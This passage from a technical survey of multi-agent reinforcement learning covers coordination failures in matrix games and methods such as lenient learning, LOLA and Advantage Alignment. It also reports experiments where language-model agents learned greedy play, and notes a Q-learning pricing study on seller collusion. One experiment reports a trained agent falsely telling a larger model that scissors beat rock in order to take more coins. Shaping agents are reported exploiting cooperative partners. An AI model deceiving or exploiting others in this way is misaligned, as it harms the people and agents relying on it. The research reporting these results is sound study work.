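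The best outcome is hard to reach, but it is quite robust once the agents reach it. If the partner plays A except when it explores, A remains the best reply for both agents as long as the partner picks at random in fewer than about half of all rounds.

In the penalty game, the agents receive 10 if both play A or both play C, and 2 if both play B. If one plays A and the other C, they receive k, which is zero or negative, and every other pair of actions pays 0. Against a partner who chooses each action with equal probability, A and C each average (10 + k)/3 and B averages 2/3, so B has the highest average when k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that larger penalties made the agents less likely to end at one of the outcomes worth 10. Unlike the climbing game, the penalty game has two equally good best outcomes, so the agents also have to settle on the same one.

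According to a theorem in the same work, Q-learners in games with a shared reward play a pure equilibrium with probability approaching one if their exploration fades suitably, though not necessarily the best equilibrium. Agents that saw their partner's actions, and so learned the value of every pair of actions, did little better than independent learners, because they still judged each action by what the partner was currently doing. They did much better when they scored each action by its best possible result, weighted by how likely the partner was to choose the matching action. With k = −10, such agents reached the payoff of 10 every time. Without the weighting they did poorly, because they could aim for different outcomes.

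In 2004, R. Paul Wiegand gave the problem in the climbing game the name relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to the best one because their actions in the worse equilibrium do better when paired with arbitrary actions by the others. They note that it requires at least three actions per agent. With only two actions, let the shared reward be x at the best outcome, y at the worse equilibrium, and u and v when the agents' choices differ. Averaging over the other agent's actions misleads the row agent only if x + u < y + v, and the column agent only if x + v < y + u. Both conditions can't hold, because adding them gives x < y, and x is the best reward. Two actions are enough in the stag hunt, where most random starts lead to hare, because the hunters receive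 different rewards when their choices differ.

### Giving less weight to bad results

In a one-round game, the ordinary Q-learning update reduces to

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ],

so the stored value follows the action's average reward. But a bad result may come from the partner's exploration and say little about the action itself. Several learning rules therefore treat good and bad results differently.

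Distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed in 2000, keeps only the best result seen so far:

Q(a) ← max( Q(a), r ).

The values start at the lowest possible reward. In the climbing game, the row agent's values rise to 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, and the column agent's highest value is also for A. To handle games with several best outcomes, the rule also makes each agent keep its current action until another has a strictly higher value. In the penalty game, the agents therefore keep the first pair of actions that earns them 10. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that their method finds the best joint policy if rewards and state changes are not random.

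Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme, using a learning rate α when a result is better than expected and a smaller rate β when it is worse. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, an agent that values A at 11 and then receives −30 lowers its value to 10.59, whereas an ordinary Q-learner would lower it to 6.9. The smaller rate is enough to reverse the ranking in the climbing game. Against a random partner, the row agent's values settle around 6.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C, and the column agent also ranks A first.

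Lenient learning, which Liviu Panait, Keith Sullivan and Sean Luke introduced in 2006, ignores most bad results early in training and fewer later on. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent uses the action. The agent always learns from results at least as good as its current estimate. It learns from a worse one with probability

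1 − exp( −1 / (θT) ),

where θ controls how long the leniency lasts. If θ is 1, this probability is about 2% at first, 39% after about 640 uses and close to 100% in the end. The learner thus starts by tracking the best result and ends by tracking the average.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, compared five methods for independent learners. They ran 500 trials of up to 5,000 rounds each and recorded how often the agents ended with the best joint action. A dash marks a combination they did not test:

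| Game | Ordinary Q-learning | WoLF-PHC | Distributed Q-learning | Hysteretic Q-learning | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, k = 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty, k = −100 | 97% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Climbing, fixed rewards | 16% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Climbing, one random reward | – | – | 7% | 82% | 100% |
| Climbing, all rewards random | – | – | – | 0% | 58% |

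WoLF-PHC, designed for competitive games, changes its policy slowly when it is doing better than its past average and quickly when it is doing worse. Recursive FMQ tracks the average and highest reward of each action, and gives the highest reward more weight the more often it occurs.

The 97% for ordinary Q-learning depended on careful tuning of how quickly the agents reduced their exploration. Multiplying exploration by 0.997 each round gave a success rate of 96.6%, but 0.998 gave 73% and 0.9 gave zero. Someone who did not already know the best outcome could not have told which of these runs had failed.

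### Why optimism misleads when rewards are random

In the version of the climbing game with one random reward, (B, B) yields 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, so (A, A) is still best. But a distributed Q-learner that has once received 14 for playing B permanently values B at 14, so it ranks B above A. This explains the drop from 100% to 7%.

If two hysteretic learners keep playing B, its value settles at 14α/(α + β), which is 12.7 with the step sizes above and so higher than the 11 for A. To bring it below 11, β has to be more than about 27% of α. But against a random partner, A looks better than C to both agents only if β is less than about 14% of α, so no fixed ratio meets both conditions. Matignon and colleagues still succeeded in 82% of trials with exploration that faded over time, but in none when all the rewards were random. Recursive FMQ handles the single random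 reward because 14 occurs only half the time at (B, B), which puts B's score halfway between 7 and 14, at 10.5, just below A's 11.

Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times per game, after tuning its settings for that game. Lenient learners found the best outcome in over 99% of runs with fixed rewards or one random reward. With all rewards random, they found it in 90% of runs, compared with 39% for distributed Q-learning, 26% for hysteretic learning and 18% for ordinary Q-learning. The best setting for θ fell from 10 million with fixed rewards to 1,000 with one random reward and 10 with all rewards random, so the right amount of leniency depends on how noisy the rewards are, which an agent does not know in advance.

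Lenient learners can also lose the best outcome after finding it. In one of Wei and Luke's runs, both agents valued A most after about 2,000 rounds. They were still exploring but no longer ignored bad results, and by round 2,500 a few mismatches had led them to switch to C. Wei and Luke reduced such losses by making agents stop exploring once their average temperature fell below a threshold, but a poorly chosen threshold causes other failures. Optimistic methods are also sensitive to starting values. If a value starts above anything the action can earn, every result looks bad and a lenient agent ignores most of them.

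More agents make it harder to tell exploration from noise. If each explores 10% of the time, at least one of two agents is exploring in 19% of rounds, and at least one of five in 41%. In a larger version of the penalty game with random rewards, Matignon and colleagues found that hysteretic learning succeeded in 99% of trials with two agents but 56% with five. The success rate of ordinary Q-learning fell from 100% to 10%.

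Another experiment used a pursuit task in which two predators had to corner moving prey on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was 10 for each capture and −50 for a collision or an attack without support. Hysteretic learners ended with about 40 captures per 1,000 steps and distributed Q-learners with about 25. The distributed Q-learners also incurred nearly twice as many penalties, because their update rule discards bad results, even those caused by the prey's random movements or the agents' own failed moves.

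### Deep learning algorithms on the same games

Neural networks let agents handle more situations than a table can hold, but they don't remove the problem. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine algorithms on both games, with 25 rounds per episode. Three were independent learners, and six shared information during training. With no penalty, all nine scored about 250, the maximum. With any penalty from −25 to −100, all nine scored about 50, or 2 per round, which is the reward when both agents play B. In the climbing game, they averaged between 170 and 195 out of a possible 275. Most averaged 175, the score for playing (B, B) in every round.

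The way the algorithms use the extra information explains why it did not help. MAPPO, one of the strongest algorithms in the benchmark's larger tasks, trains each agent's policy with a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the full state. This critic does not estimate what would happen if the partner acted differently, so each agent still learns which action does best against its partner's current behaviour. VDN represents the value of a joint action as a sum of one number per agent. For the climbing game under random play, the closest such sum ranks each agent's actions by their average reward, so both agents choose C.

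These algorithms can coordinate when failed attempts carry no penalty. In level-based foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food, some of which they can lift only together. In one small task where two agents had to lift every item together, agents trained with each of the three independent learning algorithms collected all the food.

### Assuming that the others will do their part

Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the question that each agent's update answers. Their agents judge an action by what it would earn if the others responded in the way that is best for the agent itself:

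value of aᵢ = max Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), taken over the others' actions a₋ᵢ.

Here Q is a critic that estimates the return of every joint action during training. In the climbing game, the row agent then values A at 11, B at 7 and C at 5, whatever its partner does. In the stag hunt, it values stag at 4 and hare at 3, so it prefers stag even while its partner still chooses at random. After training, each agent acts on its own observations.

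The idea resembles distributed Q-learning, but it takes the maximum over estimated averages instead of individual results. A critic that takes both agents' actions as input can learn that (B, B) averages 7 even if it sometimes yields 14. The method therefore needs more information during training than an independent learner has.

The assumption that the other agents will do what is best for oneself is reasonable only in what Christianos and colleagues call no-conflict games, where the same joint policies are best for every agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent would assume that the other cooperates, and would defect because that earns a higher reward. At a junction where each driver wants to go first, each would assume that the other gives way, and they would crash. Even in a no-conflict game, the others must have learned their part of the best joint policy, and partners trained separately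 may not have.

Christianos and colleagues tested the method on all 21 distinct no-conflict games with two agents and two actions each. The method found the best outcome in all five runs of every game, as did Friend-Q, a method from 2001 that makes the same assumption but learns only action values. This result is weaker than it may appear, because 15 of the games have only one equilibrium. Independent Q-learning and MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO, failed in some runs of three games. Those three games resemble the stag hunt. In one of them, both actions earn an average of 2.5 against a random partner, so at the start of training the average rewards don't favour the action that leads to the better equilibrium.

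In a comparison with seven other algorithms on larger games, Pareto Actor-Critic was the only method to find the best outcome in all three matrix games: the penalty game with k = −100 and the climbing games with two and three agents. Friend-Q solved both climbing games but not the penalty game, where its agents sometimes aimed for different best outcomes and received −100. The assumption alone cannot prevent this, because it makes A and C equally attractive. Christianos and colleagues credit their method's success to its separately learned policy, which can settle on one of the two.

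MAPPO and MAA2C also solved this penalty game, although both had failed with the same penalty in the earlier benchmark. The two experiments used different training settings, including whether the agents shared one network. The earlier failures therefore do not show that these algorithms cannot solve the penalty game. Both algorithms failed in the climbing game in both experiments.

The three harder tasks took place on grids:

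- In Boulder Push, two agents earned 0.1 each time they pushed a boulder together and lost 0.1 if one pushed alone, with a further reward for finishing. Pareto Actor-Critic had the highest returns. They were negative for the first half of training, because the agents kept trying to push together despite the penalties.
- In foraging with two agents, lifting the food together paid 1 and a failed attempt cost 0.6. Only Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant of it earned clearly more than zero.
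- In foraging with three agents, where some food needed all three, Pareto Actor-Critic came close to the maximum of 1. MAPPO reached about 0.6.

The foraging penalty has the same effect as the penalty in the climbing game. Suppose both agents are next to the food and the partner chooses at random among its five actions. Trying to lift then earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.28 on average. Lifting is worthwhile only if the partner also tries to lift with probability above 37.5%, so ordinary learners soon stop trying.

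The main drawback is the computation needed to search over the other agents' actions. With ten agents and five actions each, an agent has to compare about two million combinations of the others' actions for each of its own. The variant avoids this by estimating values only for single agents and pairs, and it learned to play StarCraft battles with seven and nine agents. But those battles had no large penalties for failed coordination, and the variant missed the best outcome in the three-agent climbing game, where rewards depend on all three actions at once.

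### From matrix games to larger environments

In a matrix game, the experimenter knows the best outcome and can change a single number, such as k, to see what causes a failure. Two agents acting at random play (A, A) in one round out of nine, so they see the reward of 11 many times. If they still end at (B, B), the cause must be how they learn from their results, because they had already encountered the better outcome.

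In larger environments, these causes occur together. Christianos and colleagues estimate that ten agents foraging on a 20 × 20 grid could face as many as 10²⁶ states, with about a million joint actions in each. Agents there may never succeed together, and a rule that ignores bad results does not help if the agents never see a good one. The best possible return is often unknown too. In the pursuit task, Matignon and colleagues could compare the methods with one another but could not say how close any came to the best joint policy.

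Gridworlds add features that a single table of rewards lacks, such as movement, delayed rewards and limited observations. But their designers still choose the penalties, and using a penalty of 0.6 instead of zero can change which algorithms succeed. These experiments don't measure how often failed cooperation carries such heavy penalties in real warehouses or road networks, so engineers can't use them to estimate how likely relative overgeneralisation is in practice.

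### Work from 2025 and 2026

EMAX, which Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a conference in 2025, addresses the problem of discovery. Each agent trains five separate value estimates and explores the action with the highest

average estimate + β × spread of the estimates,

where β here is the weight on uncertainty. If an action's reward depends on what the others do, its results vary and the five estimates disagree, so the agent tries that action more often. As the agents learn to coordinate reliably, the results become steadier and the extra exploration fades. After training, the five estimates choose actions by majority vote, which makes an error in any one of them less harmful.

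In 11 foraging and warehouse tasks with individual rewards, EMAX nearly tripled the final returns of independent deep Q-learning. In 21 tasks with a shared reward, it raised the returns of independent deep Q-learning by 60%, of VDN by 47%, and of QMIX, a more flexible variant of VDN, by 538%. The QMIX figure is so large partly because ordinary QMIX got no reward in several tasks. Independent learners with EMAX also outperformed every competing method, including MAPPO, in four of six warehouse tasks, where rewards are rare. Training five networks per agent takes a lot of computation, but larger single networks given a similar amount did significantly worse.

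Schäfer and colleagues did not test the climbing or penalty game, and their results do not show that EMAX overcomes relative overgeneralisation. Trying A more often does not raise A's average reward unless the partner also plays A more often.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave agents far more information. OpenAI's language model o4-mini wrote each agent's policy as a short program. The agents took turns, and at each turn the model read the partner's program and revised the agent's own program in response to test results. Agents reached the best outcome in the climbing game almost immediately and in the penalty game after a single update. But they could read each other's policies, and the model's instructions included the game, so they did not have to infer their partner's behavior from a run of bad rewards. The games may also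 have been in the model's training data, since they had been in the literature since 1998.

The same method was unstable in a foraging task where both agents were needed to lift each item. Average returns swung widely and fell late in training, and the procedure kept the best joint policy it had recorded, which came from the sixteenth update. The climbing game is also still used with ordinary learners. *QSIM* (2026), a method for correcting inflated value estimates, uses it to test whether agents can escape a local optimum.

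## Experiments where the agents' rewards conflict

In the prisoner's dilemma, each learner gains by defecting whatever the other does, so better coordination alone won't help them. Experiments with such games therefore have to test both whether the agents learn to cooperate and how they fare against a partner that defects.

### Dilemmas played out over time

For decades researchers studied social dilemmas as tables with one cooperative and one defecting action, but in a shared fishery, cooperation is a pattern of behaviour over many steps. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) extend social dilemmas to stochastic games. They classify policies as cooperative or defecting by some measure of behaviour, play them against each other, and enter the average returns in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma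 if mutual cooperation gives a higher average return than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other, and if agents have at least one of two motives to defect. The motive is greed if, against a cooperator, defecting gives a higher return than cooperating, and fear if the same is true against a defector. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, and the stag hunt has only fear.

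In the Gathering game, two independent deep Q-learners collected apples and could fire a beam that removed the other agent for a while. Firing earned no reward, but a hit left all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the other agent for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful.

### Language models trained on their own rewards

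Those networks started with no habits at all. Language models have read a great deal about cooperation, and further training has taught them something like human social norms. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether these habits survive training on individual reward. They used four small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Each model played three games of ten rounds:

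- **Repeated prisoner's dilemma.** The rewards were those of the original prisoner's dilemma above. The instructions called the actions A and B and did not name the game, so that the models could not simply recall the standard advice.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divided hats, books and balls. Each type of item was worth 1 or 10 apiece to each agent, and both knew all the values. Each agent claimed a quantity, and if the claims exceeded the supply, the agents received shares in proportion to their claims.
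- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divided ten coins. Each had a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the coins were worth 10 apiece to the agent with the winning hand and 1 apiece to the other. Each agent sent one message before making its claim.

In both splitting games, the total reward is highest if each item goes to the agent that values it more. But in any single round an agent earns the most by claiming everything.

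The training method was a multi-agent version of GRPO, a common method for training language models. Two copies of the model played several complete games from the same random starting conditions. The method compared an agent's return in each game with its average return in the others, then made text that led to better returns more likely. Each agent's updates used only its own reward.

Every model ended at the greedy level in every game. That level was 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma (versus 3 under full cooperation), 82.5 in Split No-Comm (versus about 127.5) and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split (versus 50). In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the greedy level, so training removed their initial cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

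Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with a random number of rounds, so the fixed number of rounds does not seem to explain this. A fixed number could matter because, if both agents know which round is the last, defecting is best in that round and, by backward reasoning, in every earlier round too.

### LOLA's extra gradient term

Opponent shaping is learning that takes account of how one's own behaviour changes what the other agents learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA. An ordinary gradient learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return given the two agents' policy parameters. A LOLA learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the ordinary learning step, of size η, that it expects the other agent to take next. For small steps, agent 1's update follows

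∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The last factor measures how much a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns, and the factor before it measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy moves in that direction. Agent 1 still pursues only its own reward.

In the stag hunt, if the hunters choose the stag with probabilities p and q, the first hunter's ordinary slope is 3q − 2. Its reward rises by 1 + 3p per unit increase in q, and its partner's slope rises by 3 per unit increase in p. The extra term is therefore 3η(1 + 3p), which is always positive and so pushes the hunter towards the stag. For two untrained hunters who each choose the stag half the time, the total slope is −0.5 + 7.5η, so they turn towards the stag if η is above 1/15.

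In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the extra term is −η(4 − p), where p is the probability of cooperating. It pushes the learner further towards defection, because the other agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. Shaping can lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only if agents can respond to past moves.

Foerster and colleagues gave their agents a memory of one round. Each agent received a reward of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The LOLA learners mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA learners reached the 50:50 equilibrium almost every time, while ordinary learners failed to settle.

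An agent also did better by switching to LOLA on its own, whether or not its opponent used LOLA. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and an ordinary learner averaged −1.99. Against a LOLA learner, the averages were −1.04 and −1.54. A more elaborate rule, which assumed that the opponent used LOLA, did no better against it. But this comparison covered only three gradient-based rules, and Foerster and colleagues thought an opponent using other search methods might exploit LOLA.

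LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, or an estimate of them. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins on a grid, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022), which tries to correct this inconsistency, points out that LOLA's extra term can be non-zero at points where ordinary learning would stop, so LOLA learners may move away from those points. For language models, the main obstacle is the amount of computation, which according to Piche and colleagues grows with the square of the number of parameters. Their models have billions of parameters.

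### Weighting actions by both agents' advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to shape opponents. They built on *LOQA* (2024), an earlier method in which an agent influences how much the other's actions are worth to it. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the agent's average return from the same state. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

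A₁(t) + βγ · S₁(t) · A₂(t),

where S₁(t) is the discounted sum of agent 1's advantages at earlier steps, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. If things have gone well for agent 1, S₁ is positive and the extra term favours actions that benefit agent 2. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that harm agent 2.

Suppose that cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 1.5 for agent 2, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If agent 1 has been doing well, with S₁ = 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.35, so cooperation becomes more likely despite its negative advantage for agent 1. If agent 1 has been doing equally badly, with S₁ = −2, the total is −2.35 and cooperation becomes less likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, small networks trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat.

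Duque and colleagues proved that the method preserves Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium, every action an agent plays has an advantage of zero, so the extra term is zero and the policies do not change. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the method has to steer agents away before they settle into it.

Agent 1's update uses agent 2's advantages and therefore agent 2's rewards, so the agents are not independent learners during training. Once trained, their policies can run without this information.

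### Cooperation without being easy to exploit

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment in eight runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperated. Against one that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too. The rewards per round in the other two games were as follows, with the first agent's reward first:

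| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |

The cooperative agent followed a fixed rule in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split, it was a model trained on the sum of both agents' rewards. Advantage Alignment agents lost almost nothing to greedy partners, while the cooperative agents lost a great deal. The Advantage Alignment agents also exploited cooperative partners in both games, so their cooperation depended partly on the threat of retaliation.

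A harder test is to freeze one policy and train a new agent against it, which is the usual check for a Nash equilibrium. In Trust-and-Split, a new agent trained on its own reward against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it after about 50 training steps. Sometimes the agent falsely said that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and claimed fewer coins.

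The new agent failed to exploit Advantage Alignment, which is good evidence of robustness but doesn't prove an exact equilibrium. In a ten-round game, an agent can still gain by claiming everything in the last round, because no punishment can follow.

The cooperative result also depended on having the agents play half their games against earlier versions of themselves. Without this, they fell back to the greedy level in Split No-Comm. With it but without the alignment term, all runs in all three games became greedy. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play in each game: 0.5, 1 and 2. When β was too large, agents could increase the alignment term by making their own results worse. Even with the chosen values, two of the eight runs in both splitting games stayed at or fell back to the greedy level. The researchers also tried another model, Olmo 3 7B, in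 Trust-and-Split without retuning, and all three runs broke down into malformed text.

### Shaping as exploitation

A shaping agent tries to increase its own return, and cooperation isn't always the best way to do that. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models, copies of Gemma 2 2B, with a method called ShapeLLM. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated its policy after every episode to increase its per-episode return. The shaper saw a running count of all outcomes so far and updated its policy only after the whole trial, to increase its total return. It could therefore learn how its behaviour in one episode changed its opponent in later ones, without seeing the opponent's parameters or calculating second derivatives.

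In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each agent 3, mutual defection gave each 1, and a lone defector got 4 while its partner got nothing. Two ordinary learners ended up with 1 each. A shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, because the opponent kept cooperating while the shaper defected almost every time. The opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so this outcome is not an equilibrium, and the folk theorem rules it out even for repeated play. The opponent was still learning, but it probably tried defection too rarely to learn that defecting would earn it more. In matching pennies, the shaper won almost every round.

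The same method helped both agents in a stag hunt where each agent got 4 from a shared stag and 1 from a shared hare. Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant with these rewards, yet nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners ended at the hare equilibrium. When one agent in the pair was a shaper, every run reached the stag equilibrium, and both agents averaged 3.96. The shaper gains most by making its partner hunt the stag, so its interests match its partner's.

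Garcia Segura and colleagues also report cooperation in a "cooperative" prisoner's dilemma, in which they raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, more than the 4 it could get by exploiting a cooperator. The shaper averaged 5.88 and the ordinary learner 2.86. With the original rewards, shaping led to exploitation.

### Which part of the update changes the outcome

If shaping helps learners reach a better equilibrium, the next question is which part of the update is responsible. Shcherbinin and colleagues, whose method enlarged the stag basin, split its update into three parts. The first is the ordinary policy gradient. The second accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later learning, and the third for how it affects the learning of its peers. They ran each combination 100 times, counting the runs that ended in cooperation:

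| Update | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning term accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the difference between 32% and 37% is well within the margin of error. A control with larger ordinary steps stayed at 27%, so the improvement did not come from step size. Even with both terms, the agents failed to cooperate in most runs of both games. Giving the correction more weight raised the share of stag hunters to 62.8%.

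The peer-learning term generally does not vanish at a Nash equilibrium, so keeping it on makes the learners settle slightly away from the equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose fading the term out once the learners have entered the right basin. They proved that ordinary gradient learning then converges to the equilibrium, provided the learners are in that basin when the term fades. In a stag hunt test, 42.5% of runs ended in cooperation with fading and 41.25% without it, so fading had no measurable effect.

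The results with neural networks were much weaker. In Overcooked, a game where two agents must cooperate to prepare food, the peer-learning version had the highest average score, 4.77. But one of its 25 runs scored 117, which accounts for nearly all of that average, and the median was zero for every method. None of the 25 runs with fading succeeded. In the neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents ended up defecting.

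### Changing the rewards instead

A simpler way to get cooperation is to keep the ordinary learning rule and give the agents different rewards. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) does this by adding an internal penalty for unequal outcomes. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma loses half of any amount by which it out-earns the other. A lone defector then receives 5 − 2.5 = 2.5:

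| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **D** | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The penalty removes greed, because defecting against a cooperator now earns 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Fear remains, because the penalty doesn't apply when both agents defect, so they earn the same as before. The new game is a stag hunt, in which cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates with probability above two thirds. Exact gradient learners follow the same paths as in the earlier stag hunt, at half the speed, so only about 22% of random starts lead to cooperation.

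The experiments used larger games in which agents maintained or harvested a shared resource. In groups of five agents that disliked earning more than the others, two consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high collective return. This aversion worked only if enough agents in the group had it. Agents that disliked earning less than the others could sustain cooperation even in small numbers, because they punished defectors.

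Reward sharing changes the game more directly. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In the two-agent prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator now gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases if s is below 0.6.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) measures the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains dominant, including cases where they give different amounts to different partners. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to stochastic games. If n agents each keep 1/n of their rewards and split the rest equally among the others, they all receive the same reward and no longer have conflicting interests.

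An ordinary learner that cooperates after such a change has learned the action that gives it the highest reward, just as it did when it defected in the original prisoner's dilemma. So the result doesn't show whether the learner could have reached cooperation with the original rewards.

The difference matters when an agent meets another that still plays for the original rewards. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperative agents, which had trained on the sum of both rewards, earned 49.9 each with one another, almost the maximum of 50. Against greedy agents they earned 17.5, less than the 27.5 they would have earned by playing greedily. In a similar negotiation game, Duque and colleagues found that small networks trained on shared rewards also cooperated with one another but did not retaliate when ordinary learners exploited them.

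A designer who controls all the agents, as in a warehouse, can still change their rewards to suit the goal of the whole system. If the agents belong to different owners, however, each owner may want to go back to its original reward. Advantage Alignment leaves the rewards unchanged, and its agents did far better against greedy partners when measured by those original rewards. But every owner would have to reveal its agent's rewards during training, and rival owners may be as reluctant to do that as to change the rewards.

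### Choosing what counts as cooperation

Almost all of these experiments involve two agents in games where the researchers know which outcome is cooperative. Commons Harvest is a more demanding test. Seven agents, each of which sees only its own surroundings, eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Duque and colleagues trained agents there with three values of β and looked at the best of ten runs for each:

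- With β = 0.5, the agents ate the apples as fast as they could.
- With β = 1, each agent guarded a bush, ate from it with moderate restraint and zapped any agent that came near.
- With β = 2, the agents rotated between bushes and left enough apples on each for them to grow back.

The rotating agents had the highest collective return, but greedy agents could exploit them. In the benchmark's evaluation, where five copies of the trained agent share the orchard with two exploiters, the bush guards did best. They scored 1.63, on a scale where random play scores zero, and the next-best method scored 0.94. So which policy does best depends on whether return is measured in a group of similar agents or among unfamiliar, greedy ones. The score of 1.63 comes from the best of ten runs, so it doesn't show how often training produces such agents.

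The basin experiments use a criterion from outside the game, such as payoff dominance or welfare, to determine which equilibria count as successes. Shcherbinin and colleagues note that such criteria can conflict, and that their method does not address the normative problem of choosing between them. None of the games here includes anyone who is affected by the outcome but receives no reward, such as the drivers who pay more when two petrol stations keep their prices high.

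## Pricing algorithms in simulation and in real markets

In the earlier example of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road, each station sets a markup, the number of cents per litre it charges above the wholesale cost. Suppose a station with markup p sells 12 − 2p + p′ thousand litres a day when the other station's markup is p′. Its best reply is a markup of (12 + p′)/4, so the only equilibrium of a single day is for both stations to set a markup of 4 cents. A company that owned both stations would set each markup at 6 cents to maximize joint profit.

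| | Both charge 4 | One charges 4, the other 6 | Both charge 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Daily profits** | €320, €320 | €400, €240 | €360, €360 |
| **Consumer surplus** | €640 | €520 | €360 |
| **Total** | €1,280 | €1,160 | €1,080 |

Consumer surplus is the value of the petrol to drivers minus what they pay for it. For the stations, this is still a prisoner's dilemma, with 6 as the cooperative price. When both move from 4 to 6, they gain €80 a day between them and drivers lose €280. Drivers pay 2 cents more on each of the 12,000 litres they still buy, or €240 in total, and lose another €40 of surplus on the 4,000 litres they no longer buy. The stations collect the €240 but give up €160 of markup on the lost sales. The outcome with the highest welfare for the two learning agents therefore has the lowest total in the table once drivers are included.

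### Learned punishment in a simulated market

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether independent Q-learners would find such an outcome. Two sellers with a cost of 1 per unit chose among 15 prices. The competitive price (the equilibrium of a single round) was about 1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was about 1.93. Each seller remembered both prices from the previous period, so it had 225 possible situations and 3,375 values to learn. The sellers could not communicate, and they explored less over time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings, and in nearly all of them, both sellers' strategies eventually stayed unchanged for 100,000 periods.

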